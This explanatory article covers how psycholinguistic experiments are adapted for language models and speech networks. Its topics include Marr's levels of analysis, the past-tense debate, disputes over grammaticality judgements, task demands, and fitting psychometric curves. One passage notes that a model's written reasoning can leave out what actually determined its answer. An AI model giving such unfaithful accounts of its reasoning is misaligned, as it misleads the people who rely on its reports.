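# Running Human Language Experiments on Neural Networks: How Models and People Are Matched and What Agreement Shows

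## What it means to test a network with a human experiment

Psycholinguistics is the branch of psychology that studies how people learn, produce and understand language. Its experiments usually give volunteers words or sentences designed for the purpose and record responses such as which word they report hearing, which verb form they choose, or how long they look at each word. Since the 1980s, and much more often since about 2016, researchers have given similar materials to artificial neural networks and compared the results with human ones. These networks are programs made of many simple connected units, and training changes the strengths of the connections, called weights. Some researchers want to understand the network, since nobody designed its inner workings by hand. Others want to learn about people, because a system that behaves like a person may also work like one. How far this is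 true is the main open question in this research.

### The logic of a controlled experiment

Nobody can watch a reader analyse a sentence. An experimenter can, however, change one property of the sentence, keep the rest fixed, and see whether the response changes. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, used sentences like this one:

*When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle.*

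Readers tend to take the vet as the one the dog scratched, then find that "took off" has no subject and have to go back. Psycholinguists call this a garden-path sentence, one whose beginning invites a reading that a later word rules out. A comma after "scratched" prevents the misreading. The two versions have the same words in the same order, so if people spend longer on "took off" when the comma is missing, the length and rarity of the words can't explain the delay. It probably occurs because readers had already settled on the wrong structure.

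Futrell and colleagues also varied the verb, replacing "scratched" with "struggled". "The vet" cannot be the object of "struggled", so a reader who uses that fact should not misread the sentence even without the comma. The test is whether the comma helps less after "struggled" than after "scratched". They ran 32 sets of such sentences through four networks and measured how improbable each network rated "took off", treating improbability as the counterpart of human reading time. A rule like this, which connects a measurement on a model to a measurement on people, is called a linking hypothesis. All four networks rated the phrase less probable when the comma was missing, but only the two trained on the most text showed a smaller effect after "struggled". Varying the comma alone would not have revealed this difference between the networks. Psychologists still disagree about whether people use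 this kind of knowledge about verbs while they read.

Controls also rule out shortcuts, which matters because networks are very good at memorising sequences of words. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (Linzen, 2019) describes a network that preferred "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" to "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?". A program that looks only at pairs of neighbouring words has the same preference, because "who is" is far more common in English than "who crying". Since the test sentences could not separate grammar from word-pair counts, the network's preference was little evidence that it knew how English forms questions.

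### The networks

Most of the sentence experiments use language models, which estimate how likely each word is to come next, given the words so far. In Linzen's example of training, the network is given "the cat" and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The next word in the text is "is", so the network's weights are adjusted to make "is" more probable in similar places. Many earlier studies used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process one word at a time and keep a running record of what came before. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which can use all the earlier words at once.

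A speech recogniser, such as OpenAI's Whisper (released in 2022), turns a sound recording into written words. Engineers usually train recognisers on recordings paired with transcripts. Because a recogniser's output is text, researchers can score it the same way they would score a listener who writes down what they heard.

Self-supervised speech models also take in sound, but they learn from audio without transcripts. In wav2vec 2.0, which Facebook researchers published in 2020, training hides parts of the recording, and the network must pick what belongs in each gap from a set of alternatives. Such a model can't output words until someone adds another component, so researchers often work from its internal activity and must decide how to turn it into something like an answer.

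### Equal accuracy, the same signature, the same strategy

When a network does well in a human experiment, a researcher might draw any of three conclusions, which differ considerably in strength.

The weakest claim of agreement is equal accuracy, where the network gets about as many items right as people do. A stronger claim is that the network shows the same performance signature, the characteristic pattern of human results across conditions, so it does worse in the same conditions as people and makes the same kinds of error. The strongest claim is that it uses the same strategy, relying on the same information and applying the same steps to it.

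Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a model may fit the human data well overall and still fail on the few contrasts the experiment was built to test. The pattern of a model's errors can also reveal a process that its average score would not. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe a test in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 appears more often in written text. A person counting the letters one by one would be very unlikely to show that gap.

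The usual terms for distinguishing these claims come from the study of vision. Marr (1982) held that one must understand any information-processing machine at three levels, which he explained with a supermarket cash register.

- **The computational level** is what the machine does and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for them in two piles makes no difference, and returning an item cancels its price. Those conditions together define addition.
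- **The algorithmic level** is how the machine writes the numbers down and by which steps it reaches the total. It might use decimal digits, adding from the right and carrying. Binary digits would give the same totals by different steps.
- **The implementation level** is the physical device. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register, with a brain in place of the wires and transistors.

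The levels constrain one another only loosely, so knowing what a system computes leaves open a wide choice of how it does so.

Equal accuracy belongs to the computational level, since it shows at most that two systems solve the same problem. A claim that they share a strategy belongs to the algorithmic level. The implementation level matters least here, because everyone accepts that computer chips and brains are physically different. A signature is harder to assign to a level because it is a body of data, but psychologists have long used such data, especially error patterns and reaction times, to infer which algorithm a person is following.

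Addition shows why that works and where it can go wrong. A child who carries digits will slip more often on 58 + 67 than on 51 + 26. A child who counts upwards in ones will slow down as the second number grows. Both may get full marks on an easy test, but we can tell them apart by which sums they find harder. However, a child who has memorised sums and practised less with large digits will also do worse on 58 + 67 than on 51 + 26. Researchers still dispute how much a match in behaviour reveals about the steps behind it. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) are more hopeful about drawing such inferences than several of the commentators they answer.

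### The past-tense debate

The founding case concerns English verbs. Most form the past tense by adding *-ed*, while some common ones, such as *go* and *come*, do not. Children's mastery of these irregular verbs follows an odd course. At first they know few past-tense forms, mostly of very common verbs, and get them right: *came*, *went*, *took*. Later, when they know many more verbs, they start to say *comed* and *goed*. At this stage they will also say *ricked* if an experimenter persuades them that *to rick* is a verb. Eventually the correct forms return. Accuracy on irregular verbs, plotted against age, makes a U. (The real record is messier: a child may use *came* and *comed* in the same conversation, and later work found many verbs going back and forth rather than following one large dip.)

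The standard explanation of how children learn the past tense was that they first memorise separate words, then discover a rule and apply it too widely, and then learn the exceptions. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, set out to show that a system containing no rule could go through the same stages. They compared such a system to a honeycomb, because a rule can describe its regular shape although the wax contains no statement of that rule.

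Their network had 460 input units and 460 output units, with a connection from every input to every output. Each unit stood for a combination of sound features across three neighbouring speech sounds, so a verb appeared as a set of active units. Every output unit added up the weights on its connections from the active inputs. Its chance of switching on was

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T))

where *net* is that sum, θ is the unit's threshold, and T sets how random the response is. Training compared the output with the correct past tense. If a unit had stayed off when it should have been on, the program raised the weights from the active inputs slightly and lowered the threshold. For the opposite error it did the reverse. Regular and irregular verbs went through the same connections, with no separate list of exceptions.

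Rumelhart and McClelland began with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and presented each one ten times. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and ran through all 420 another 190 times. They calculated how well each candidate form (*gave*, *give*, *gived*, *gaved*) accounted for the active output units, and took the result as a rough guide to how likely a speaker would be to say it. The correct irregular forms grew steadily stronger during the first ten rounds. They weakened at round 11, when the new verbs were added, and until about round 30 forms like *gived* and *gaved* were together stronger than the correct one. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. Its performance on irregular verbs had followed the U-shaped curve seen in children, with the same kind of error at the low point.

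Like children, the network was also less likely to add *-ed* to verbs that already end in *t* or *d*, such as *hit*, although its designers had not aimed for this.

Two years later, Pinker and Prince published a long critique, *On Language and Connectionism*. They were impressed by how explicit the model was, but they attacked nearly every part of it. They objected that the dip in the U-shaped curve began exactly where the training set changed. Regular verbs made up 20% of the first set and 80% of the second, and this increase pushed the weights towards *-ed*. They argued that the same network could produce almost any curve if the order of the verbs were changed.

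Rumelhart and McClelland had partly foreseen this. They admitted that their training exaggerated the suddenness of the change, but suggested that a child's vocabulary also grows explosively, so the verbs a child is ready to learn from become more regular even if the speech around the child does not. To check this, Pinker and Prince counted the verbs in records of four children's speech. The regular share stayed close to 50% throughout, with no consistent rise before or during the stage when the errors began. Plural nouns provided similar evidence. Even the most common English nouns are overwhelmingly regular, so children have no early period dominated by irregular plurals. Yet one of the children, Adam, said *feet* nine times from the age of two before he first said *foots* at three.

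They also sketched a toy learner that used rules. It kept several candidate rules and scored each by multiplying the number of verbs that had followed it by how closely the new verb fitted it. An irregular pattern seen once, with a fit of 0.75, scores 0.75. The *-ed* rule, with a fit of 0.2, scores 0.4 after two examples and 0.8 after four. The *-ed* rule then wins, and the learner makes an error on a verb it used to get right. Systems with and without rules can therefore show the same dip for much the same reason.

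This part of the critique is hard to answer. The network reproduced the dip seen in children, but a change in its input caused that dip, and the children's records show no such change. But the critique does not establish that the dip in children is a sign that they have learned a rule. Pinker and Prince thought the most likely explanation was that young children have not yet connected each verb with its past form, and so have nothing to generalise from.

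The wider debate was never settled. Seidenberg and Plaut (2014), in *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents*, looked back after 25 years and found it unclear who had won. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, reopened the debate with modern networks, which overcame many of the old objections. Corkery and colleagues (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, agreed about the progress but still found too little evidence that such networks are good models of how people inflect verbs. A Spanish case also suggests that a network can learn verb forms accurately without generalizing them as people do. In *tener*, as in some other verbs, the "I" form of the present (*tengo*) shares an irregular stem with the subjunctive (*tenga*). *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) reports that transformers learned this pattern from examples but extended it to invented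 verbs quite differently from people. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, though, since the people saw the invented verbs in sentences and the networks did not.

The broader revival came with experiments on sentences. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained an LSTM to say whether the next verb should be singular or plural after openings such as "The keys to the cabinet". It was wrong only 0.83% of the time overall, but its error rate rose to around 6% when the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, a case where people also make mistakes. A language model trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder cases, and they concluded that such training was not enough. Gulordava and colleagues had overturned that conclusion by 2018, obtaining high accuracy from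 next-word training alone in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian, as Linzen and Baroni (2020) recount in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*. Rumelhart and McClelland had needed to build a network for their one experiment, but researchers could now run sentence after sentence through an existing language model, much as they would with a volunteer.

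## Turning the human task into a model task

A volunteer in a grammar experiment reads the instructions, looks at a sentence and presses a key, but a language model outputs only probabilities for the next word. Researchers therefore have to decide what input to give the model and which of its probabilities to treat as the key press. These decisions can reverse a result. Two groups who tested the same models in 2023 and 2024, partly on the same sentences, came to opposite conclusions about whether the models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

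### The four stages

Shah and colleagues divide a comparison into four stages. First, researchers adapt the task so that the model and the volunteers do equivalent things. Second, they state the linking hypothesis. Third, they check how well the model's results fit the volunteers' results. Fourth, they repeat the work with other models, or with altered versions of the same model, to find out which features the match depends on.

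One example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which a person works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing piece. In 2023, Webb and colleagues replaced the shapes with digits so that a language model could take the test. To compare the model with people, a researcher could put the puzzle in a prompt and treat the model's choice as its answer, or look for the rule in the model's internal activity. The researcher could then check whether the model makes more errors on the puzzles that people find harder. Even a good fit in a single model shows only that such a system can produce the human pattern. To learn why it does, researchers have to change something and see whether the pattern remains.

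Adapting a task for a model can change what it measures, although Shah and colleagues describe this step as often straightforward and consider the linking hypothesis the hardest part. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 models text versions of 13 psychological tests. One was digit span, in which people repeat a list of digits from memory. The list stayed in the models' input while they answered, so they didn't have to remember it. They scored 75% on nine-digit lists, against 33% for people, but only 61% when they had to give three digits in reverse order, against 96% for people. Hou and colleagues therefore don't treat these scores as measurements of memory capacity.

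### Ways of getting a response

The most common test of grammar compares the probabilities of two sentences, according to *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026). The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. In practice researchers add logarithms:

log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + log P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) + …

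The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. This assumes that the two sentences don't differ in any other way that affects their probability. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Cordelia went to the store herself", which is grammatical, and "He went to the store herself", which is not. A model could give the second sentence a higher probability just because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia".

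Surprisal uses the same probabilities, usually for one word at a time. It is the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context. With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. Researchers usually link higher surprisal to slower reading, which assumes that reading effort depends on how predictable a word is. They also have to choose a model, because models give different values and larger ones do not necessarily match readers better.

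Prompting means giving the model written instructions and reading its reply. The model must interpret the question and reply in the right format, and a small change of wording can change its answer. Prompting therefore may not be the fairest method, even though people and models can receive the same words. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) advises researchers to vary the wording and order of a prompt, and to try several models, to see how much the result depends on these choices.

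Researchers can also look inside the network, if its makers allow it. A network represents each word or sentence as a long list of numbers, and researchers can calculate how close two lists are. This method assumes that distance between lists corresponds to similarity in people's minds. If people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, the list for "robin" should be closer to the list for "bird" than the list for "penguin" is. The network has many layers, each with its own lists, and there are several ways to measure distance, so researchers have a lot of freedom to find a match.

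A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off the network's internal activity. To look for grammaticality, they would train it on the activity produced by sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, then test it on new sentences. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about grammaticality, but the network may not use it. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend disrupting the relevant components and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the theory predicts.

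Some recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have begun to treat the length of that text as a counterpart of human response time. This assumes that the text reflects how the model reached its answer, which is not always true. A model can write a justification that leaves out what determined its answer, and in some cases researchers have found the answer in the model's internal activity before it started writing its reasoning.

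The same model can give different results depending on which of its outputs is compared with the human response. When Hou and colleagues asked models how confident they were, the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than people's confidence did. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers separated them about as well as people's confidence did.

### One sentence pair, two measurements

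The same thing can happen with a single test item. This pair comes from Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*:

*Rachelle had bought that chair.*

*Rachelle had bought that chairs.*

They tested pairs like this in two ways. The probabilities below are invented to show how the methods work.

The first four words of the sentences are identical and contribute equally to both totals, so we only need to compare the last word. Suppose the model gives "chair" a probability of 0.02 after "Rachelle had bought that" and "chairs" a probability of 0.0004. If the full stop is equally likely after either word, the grammatical sentence is 50 times as probable, and the model gets the item right.

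For the prompted version, Hu and Frank numbered the two sentences and asked "Which of the following two sentences is more grammatically correct in English?" They then compared the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next word. They ran each item twice, swapping the order of the sentences, so a tendency to answer "1" whatever the question would favor each sentence once.

| | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Result |
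|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical sentence first | 0.60 | 0.30 | Right |
| Grammatical sentence second | 0.50 | 0.40 | Wrong |

The model scores 50%, the same as guessing. Its grammar did affect the answer, since "2" became more probable when the second sentence was the good one, but not enough to outweigh its bias toward "1". Something similar may have happened in the real experiment, where models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, scored barely above 50% with the prompt but generally scored higher with direct comparison.

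### The dispute over grammaticality judgements

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, prompted two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and the original ChatGPT to judge sentences. They chose eight grammatical phenomena, such as adjective order, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. They asked the models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each of the 80 sentences. Eighty native speakers answered the same question, each judging the ten sentences for one phenomenon ten times each.

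The models were right 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. About 75% of their answers were "yes". The later version of GPT-3 answered "yes" 89% of the time, so it was right about nearly all the grammatical sentences and wrong about most of the ungrammatical ones. The answers were also unstable. On average, almost two of the ten replies to a sentence differed from the majority. Counting only majority replies raised the share of "yes" to 85%, so the instability did not cause the low accuracy. People were much more accurate on the ungrammatical sentences and changed their answers less often than the models did. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

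Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. They wrote a partner for each of the 80 sentences, changing only the grammatical feature being tested, and compared the probabilities that the two GPT-3 models gave to the sentences in each pair. The grammatical sentence was more probable in all or nearly all the pairs for every phenomenon except clauses nested inside other clauses, where people were also below chance, at 47.1%. The more surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, the less often people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models.

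They also questioned the answer key. Dentella and colleagues had marked sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but the volunteers disagreed in 43% of their judgements of such sentences. Some volunteers accepted "themselves" as a singular pronoun, which was an error under the key, so a model that agrees with them is marked wrong.

People also had to press C for correct or N for incorrect, while the models could write anything. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the volunteers, the "yes" bias disappeared in all of them except the earlier GPT-3. The difference in instructions therefore accounts for much of the bias. Both GPT-3 models still scored near chance, but two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, did better than the volunteers even by the original key.

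Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, pointed out that more than half the sentences in the new comparison were not theirs. They also criticized the coding of the prompted answers, because Hu and colleagues had counted the final letter of one model's reply, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", as a correct answer. Their main objection was that people judge sentences one at a time, without needing a second one for comparison. If surprisal reflects grammaticality, they argued, a cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found in the new data sorted only 60% of the sentences correctly for one GPT-3 model and 58% for the other.

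The 2025 analysis by Hu and colleagues tries to explain why no such cut-off exists. In their account, the probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to express its message, and on whether the sentence expresses that message grammatically. Suppose speakers make an error with a small probability ε, and each error can take any of K forms. If P(m) is the probability of the message, then roughly

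P(grammatical sentence) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(same message with one error) ≈ (1 − ε) × (ε/K) × P(m)

Dividing the second by the first leaves ε/K, which doesn't depend on the message, so comparing two sentences with the same message isolates the grammar. Unrelated sentences have different messages, and that difference can easily be larger than the effect of an error. For example, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

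The researchers tested this on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. For English they used GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. The models chose correctly in about 80% of the pairs. When the researchers mixed all the English sentences together, none of five scoring methods, including ones that correct for length or word frequency, separated the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones well. The best score was 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

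Comparing paired sentences answers the argument that a model without a probability cut-off for grammaticality cannot have learned grammar, but it does not make a probability equivalent to a judgement. A volunteer can reject a sentence without seeing its partner, and comparing pairs does not test whether a model can do the same. To compare people and models on single sentences, researchers need another way to get judgements from the model, such as a carefully designed prompt or a probe.

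Retests on newer models have been small so far. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) took seven sentences that critics had used to show that models fail at grammar, and asked 120 people to rate them from 1 to 7. The average rating contradicted the official answer for six of the seven. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) correlated with the human ones at 0.60. When GPT-4o was prompted to answer as a linguist who studies language in use, the correlation rose to 0.89. When it was prompted to answer as an expert in formal syntax, it matched the official answers on five of the seven, as did GPT-5.1 (2025). The experiment is too small to settle much about grammar, but it shows how much the prompt affects which kind of judgement a model gives.

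Some newer models still favour "yes", but others favour "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that turning a neutral A/B question into a yes/no question, in English, raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203% across five models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong biases in both directions among current models on logic questions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) explains that a single yes/no question cannot show why a model gave its answer, because the answer depends on the model's verdict, on the word "yes" itself and on which option comes first. Experimenters can separate these effects by reversing the question and the order of the options.

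### Performance, competence and task demands

Linguists have a standard way to describe this kind of disagreement, which is Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Competence is what a person or system can do under good conditions, and performance is what it actually does on a given occasion. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives the extreme example of someone whose view is blocked, who cannot read the page but has not lost the ability to read. Firestone applied the distinction to machines in 2020, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. As *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises the argument, people and machines often take a test under different conditions, so a difference in their scores may come from the conditions rather than from their competence.

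If researchers can explain any failure as a problem of performance, no result will ever show that a model lacks an ability. They therefore need independent evidence for that explanation.

Hu and Frank looked for such evidence using the idea of task demands, which comes from research on children. A task demand is a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. Infants of six to nine months can look towards an object when they hear its name, well before they can say the name, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Extra demands should lower performance most in those with the fewest resources to handle them, so the gap between an easy and a demanding version of a test should be largest in small models and shrink as models grow.

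Hu and Frank tested 13 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On two sets of problems, they compared having the models write the answer with having them pick it from a fixed set of options, called a forced choice. On two other tests, one of grammar and one of predicting the last word of a passage, they compared direct probabilities with prompted answers. The performance gap between the two methods shrank significantly, in the statistical sense, as model size increased in every test except a set of trick questions with tempting wrong answers. The evidence was fairly weak for the grammar test (p = 0.046), where the gap changed little in the Pythia and OLMo model families.

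Hu and Frank found a similar effect during training. They gave two of the tests to one 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at different points in its training, and in both tests it did well on the less demanding version earlier. A researcher who used only the demanding version might therefore have concluded that an ability appeared suddenly at a certain size or stage of training, when the model had only become better at taking the test.

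This makes it plausible that the old GPT-3 models had learned more grammar than their prompted answers suggested, but it doesn't show that their grammar was like ours. People find it easy to say whether a short sentence sounds right, and the models' answers did differ from theirs, whatever the cause. Dentella and colleagues regard this difference as evidence against human-like competence. Futrell and Mahowald think a model can learn grammar without being able to judge sentences on request, and they suggest that it may answer such questions with quite a different system from the one it uses to write ordinary text. If they are right, prompted judgements are a poor guide to how a model processes sentences, even when the judgements are correct.

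Task demands affect people too. Rakshit and colleagues gave volunteers short puzzles about who had kissed or avoided whom, with a question after each. People who could look back at the statements while answering scored 85%, while those who saw the question only after the statements had disappeared scored 73%. GPT-4 scored between the two groups, so whether it was above or below "human level" depended on how people took the test. GPT-5 did better than both groups.

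### What counts as a participant

An experiment with 80 volunteers supports a conclusion about people in general because the volunteers differ from one another. A trained network has fixed weights and should give the same probabilities for the same sentence every time, so running it 80 times is not equivalent to testing 80 participants.

One way to get variation is to sample the model's answers repeatedly. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At zero it always picks the most probable word, and at higher settings repeated runs give different replies. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) asked both people and models each question three times and scored whether their accuracy stayed the same. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) notes that inconsistent answers limit accuracy, since a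 model that goes against its majority answer in three replies out of ten can be right at most seven times. But repeated answers describe the uncertainty of one model, and more runs only measure that uncertainty more precisely.

Rakshit and colleagues think comparing this instability with human inconsistency tells us little, because people tire or learn from earlier items, while a model's stability depends mostly on its temperature. A model that receives the same question twice in one conversation may also respond as if the repetition meant its first answer was wrong. Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical replies. Companies also sometimes change a model without changing its name, so *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) used only dated versions of its models.

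It is usually better to vary the test material. *Davinci the Dualist*, a study of how GPT-3 answers questions about minds and bodies, treated its test items as the random sample and repeated the experiment with several wordings. If an effect holds across 32 sentences, it probably does not depend on the words of any one of them. The conclusion is still about a single model, but it extends to sentences that the researchers did not test.

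Testing a claim about a type of network requires several networks of that type. The closest counterpart to a group of people is a set of models with the same design and training text but different seeds, the random numbers that set their starting weights and often the order of the training examples. Each model therefore has its own learning history. If nine out of ten models show the human pattern, it probably comes from the design or the text. If only two do, a match in a single published model might be luck. Training ten small LSTMs takes little compute, but few researchers have enough to train a large model ten times.

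Researchers who study large models often compare published ones instead. These models are not all independent, because those from the same family tend to share training data and design. To account for this, Hou and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their averages by drawing whole families at random 5,000 times. Their 54 models came from 23 families, so the effective sample was much closer to 23 than to 54. Rakshit and colleagues did not pool different models at all, because models with different designs and training data do not form a natural population.

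What should stand in for the human participants depends on the claim. For a claim about one model, the sentences are the sample and the model is a single case. A claim about a design or a training method requires models trained from different random seeds, and a claim about language models in general requires models from different families. Sampling repeated answers from one model is useful for comparing the spread of its replies with the spread among people, but the two can match for different reasons. If 70% of volunteers accept a sentence, most of them may be quite sure of their answer and disagree with the rest, whereas a model that answers "yes" in 70% of its runs produces the same figure without any disagreement between individuals.

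## Fitting the same response curve to people and models

Some experiments change a sound in small steps and record how people's answers change. A researcher might make eleven versions of a consonant, from a clear "d" at step 0 to a clear "t" at step 10, and count how often listeners report "t" at each step. The count usually stays low for several steps, climbs quickly and then levels off, making an S-shaped graph. Psychologists summarise this graph with a psychometric function, a curve that gives the proportion of a given response at each level of the stimulus. If the same kind of curve fits a network's answers, researchers can compare the network with people using the few numbers that describe each curve.

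### The four numbers behind the curve

A common version of the curve is

P(x) = g + (1 − g − l) / (1 + exp(−b(x − a)))

where x is the stimulus level and P(x) is the proportion of "t" responses, or of correct answers if the task has them. Four numbers set its shape.

- The threshold, a, is the level at which the curve is halfway between its lowest and highest values. On a continuum between two speech sounds it marks the category boundary, where responses switch from one sound to the other.
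- The slope, b, sets how sharply responses change around the threshold.
- The guess rate, g, is the lowest value of the curve. Someone who hears only noise and has to name one of ten digits will be right about one time in ten, so g is 0.1.
- The lapse rate, l, is the gap between the highest value and 100%. It allows for trials that people get wrong for reasons unrelated to the stimulus level, such as a sneeze.

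The threshold is the point halfway up the curve, so the accuracy it marks depends on how often guessing is correct. If a task has two options and one is correct, guessing gives 50%, so the curve runs from 50% to 100% and the threshold is at 75% correct. Thresholds from two studies can therefore refer to different levels of performance.

The slope matters as much as the threshold, as an invented example shows. Listeners hear the consonant before "-each" in one condition and before "-eep" in the other. "Teach" and "deep" are words, while "deach" and "teep" are not, so listeners accept a less clear "t" before "-each". Their threshold is 4 before "-each" and 6 before "-eep". Their slope is 1, and the example leaves out guesses and lapses. At step 5 before "-each", exp(−1 × (5 − 4)) is 0.37, so the curve gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73% "t" responses. A network has the same two thresholds but a slope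 of 0.25.

| Responses of "t" at step 5 | Before "-each" (threshold 4) | Before "-eep" (threshold 6) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, slope 1 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| Network, slope 0.25 | 56% | 44% | 12 points |

The context moves the threshold by two steps for both people and the network, but it changes far more of the people's answers. The network is also poor at the basic task. Before "-each", it labels the clearest "d" as "t" 27% of the time, compared with 2% for people. The threshold shift alone would make the two look the same, so reports of such shifts in speech networks may hide differences like these.

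Averaging people's responses can also distort the slope. Suppose two listeners both have a slope of 1, but one has a threshold of 3 and the other a threshold of 7. Each listener's "t" responses climb by about 25 percentage points per step around their threshold, but the average of their curves climbs by only about 10 points per step at step 5. A network with a slope of 1 would therefore look steeper than people, even though its slope matches both listeners' slopes. Fitting a curve to each person first and then averaging the thresholds and slopes is safer.

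### Finding the best curve

Suppose 7 of 10 answers at step 5 are "t". That result is about one and a half times as probable under a curve that predicts 73% as under one that predicts 56%. Maximum-likelihood fitting makes this comparison for all the steps together. If k of the n answers at a level are "t", that level contributes

k log P(x) + (n − k) log(1 − P(x))

and a program adjusts a, b, g and l until the total is as high as possible.

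This method is very sensitive to mistakes on easy trials. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, give the example of an observer who tries to detect a faint image, with 50 trials at each of six levels. The observer makes no errors at the strongest level until the last trial, then blinks and guesses wrongly. With the lapse rate fixed at 0, that one error lowers the estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560. An error is nearly impossible where the curve reaches 100%, so the fit has to flatten the whole curve to account for it. When Wichmann and Hill let the lapse rate vary between 0 and 0.06, the slope barely changed, to 1.062. In their simulations, fixing the lapse rate at 0 could make the estimated slope up to 30% too low. Adding more trials did not correct this, and it made the wrong estimate look more certain.

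It is less clear what a lapse rate means for a network, which can't miss a stimulus by blinking. A network's curve can still level off below 100%, perhaps because it never learned to recognise some speakers. A shallow slope or a narrow range of stimuli can also cause errors on the easiest trials, so *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts as lapses only the errors that would remain however strong the stimulus became. The network in the example above got the clearest "d" wrong 27% of the time, even though its lapse rate was zero. To distinguish lapses from other errors, researchers need trials at levels where the curve has flattened out. Without them, the data contain almost no information about the lapse rate, according to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a program for fitting these curves.

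The fitted numbers also need error bars, which researchers often get by bootstrapping. A program uses the fitted curve to simulate a new set of answers, with the same number of trials at the same levels, then fits a curve to those answers. It repeats this many times, perhaps 2,000, and the middle 95% of the new thresholds forms a 95% confidence interval. The program can instead resample the recorded answers, but Wichmann and Hill prefer simulation in *The psychometric function II* because simulation treats each recorded proportion as a noisy measurement.

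Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, used bootstrapping on simulated decision-makers who earn a reward for correct answers but incur a cost for telling similar stimuli apart. Each made 100 choices at each of 19 levels. The slope was 7.8 at the lowest reward (90% interval 4.3 to 11.8) and 15.8 at the highest (13.7 to 18.3), while the threshold was 0.50 at both. The fitted lapse rates fell from about 21% to about 1%, although the simulation included no equivalent of a sneeze or a blink. A lapse rate therefore describes where the curve levels off but does not by itself identify the cause.

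Bootstrapping measures only the uncertainty from having a limited number of trials. Wichmann and Hill warn that it cannot replace repeating the experiment. For a network, it also cannot show how much the curve would change after retraining from a different random seed.

### Probabilities and sampled answers

Researchers measure a person's response rate by counting answers. For a language model, they can either treat the probability of an answer as the response rate or sample answers and count them. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used both methods for answers on a scale from 1 to 5. When a model's probabilities were available, the researchers used the probabilities of the five digits. Otherwise, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1.

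At that temperature the program picks each answer with the probability the model gave it, so the two methods agree given enough answers, but ten are too few. If the true probability is 73%, the share observed in ten answers will typically be off by about 14 points, more than the whole effect of context on the network in the example. Fitting a curve helps because it combines the answers from all levels. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) did this with ten yes/no answers per condition, to find the contrast at which models that accept images report a pattern half the time.

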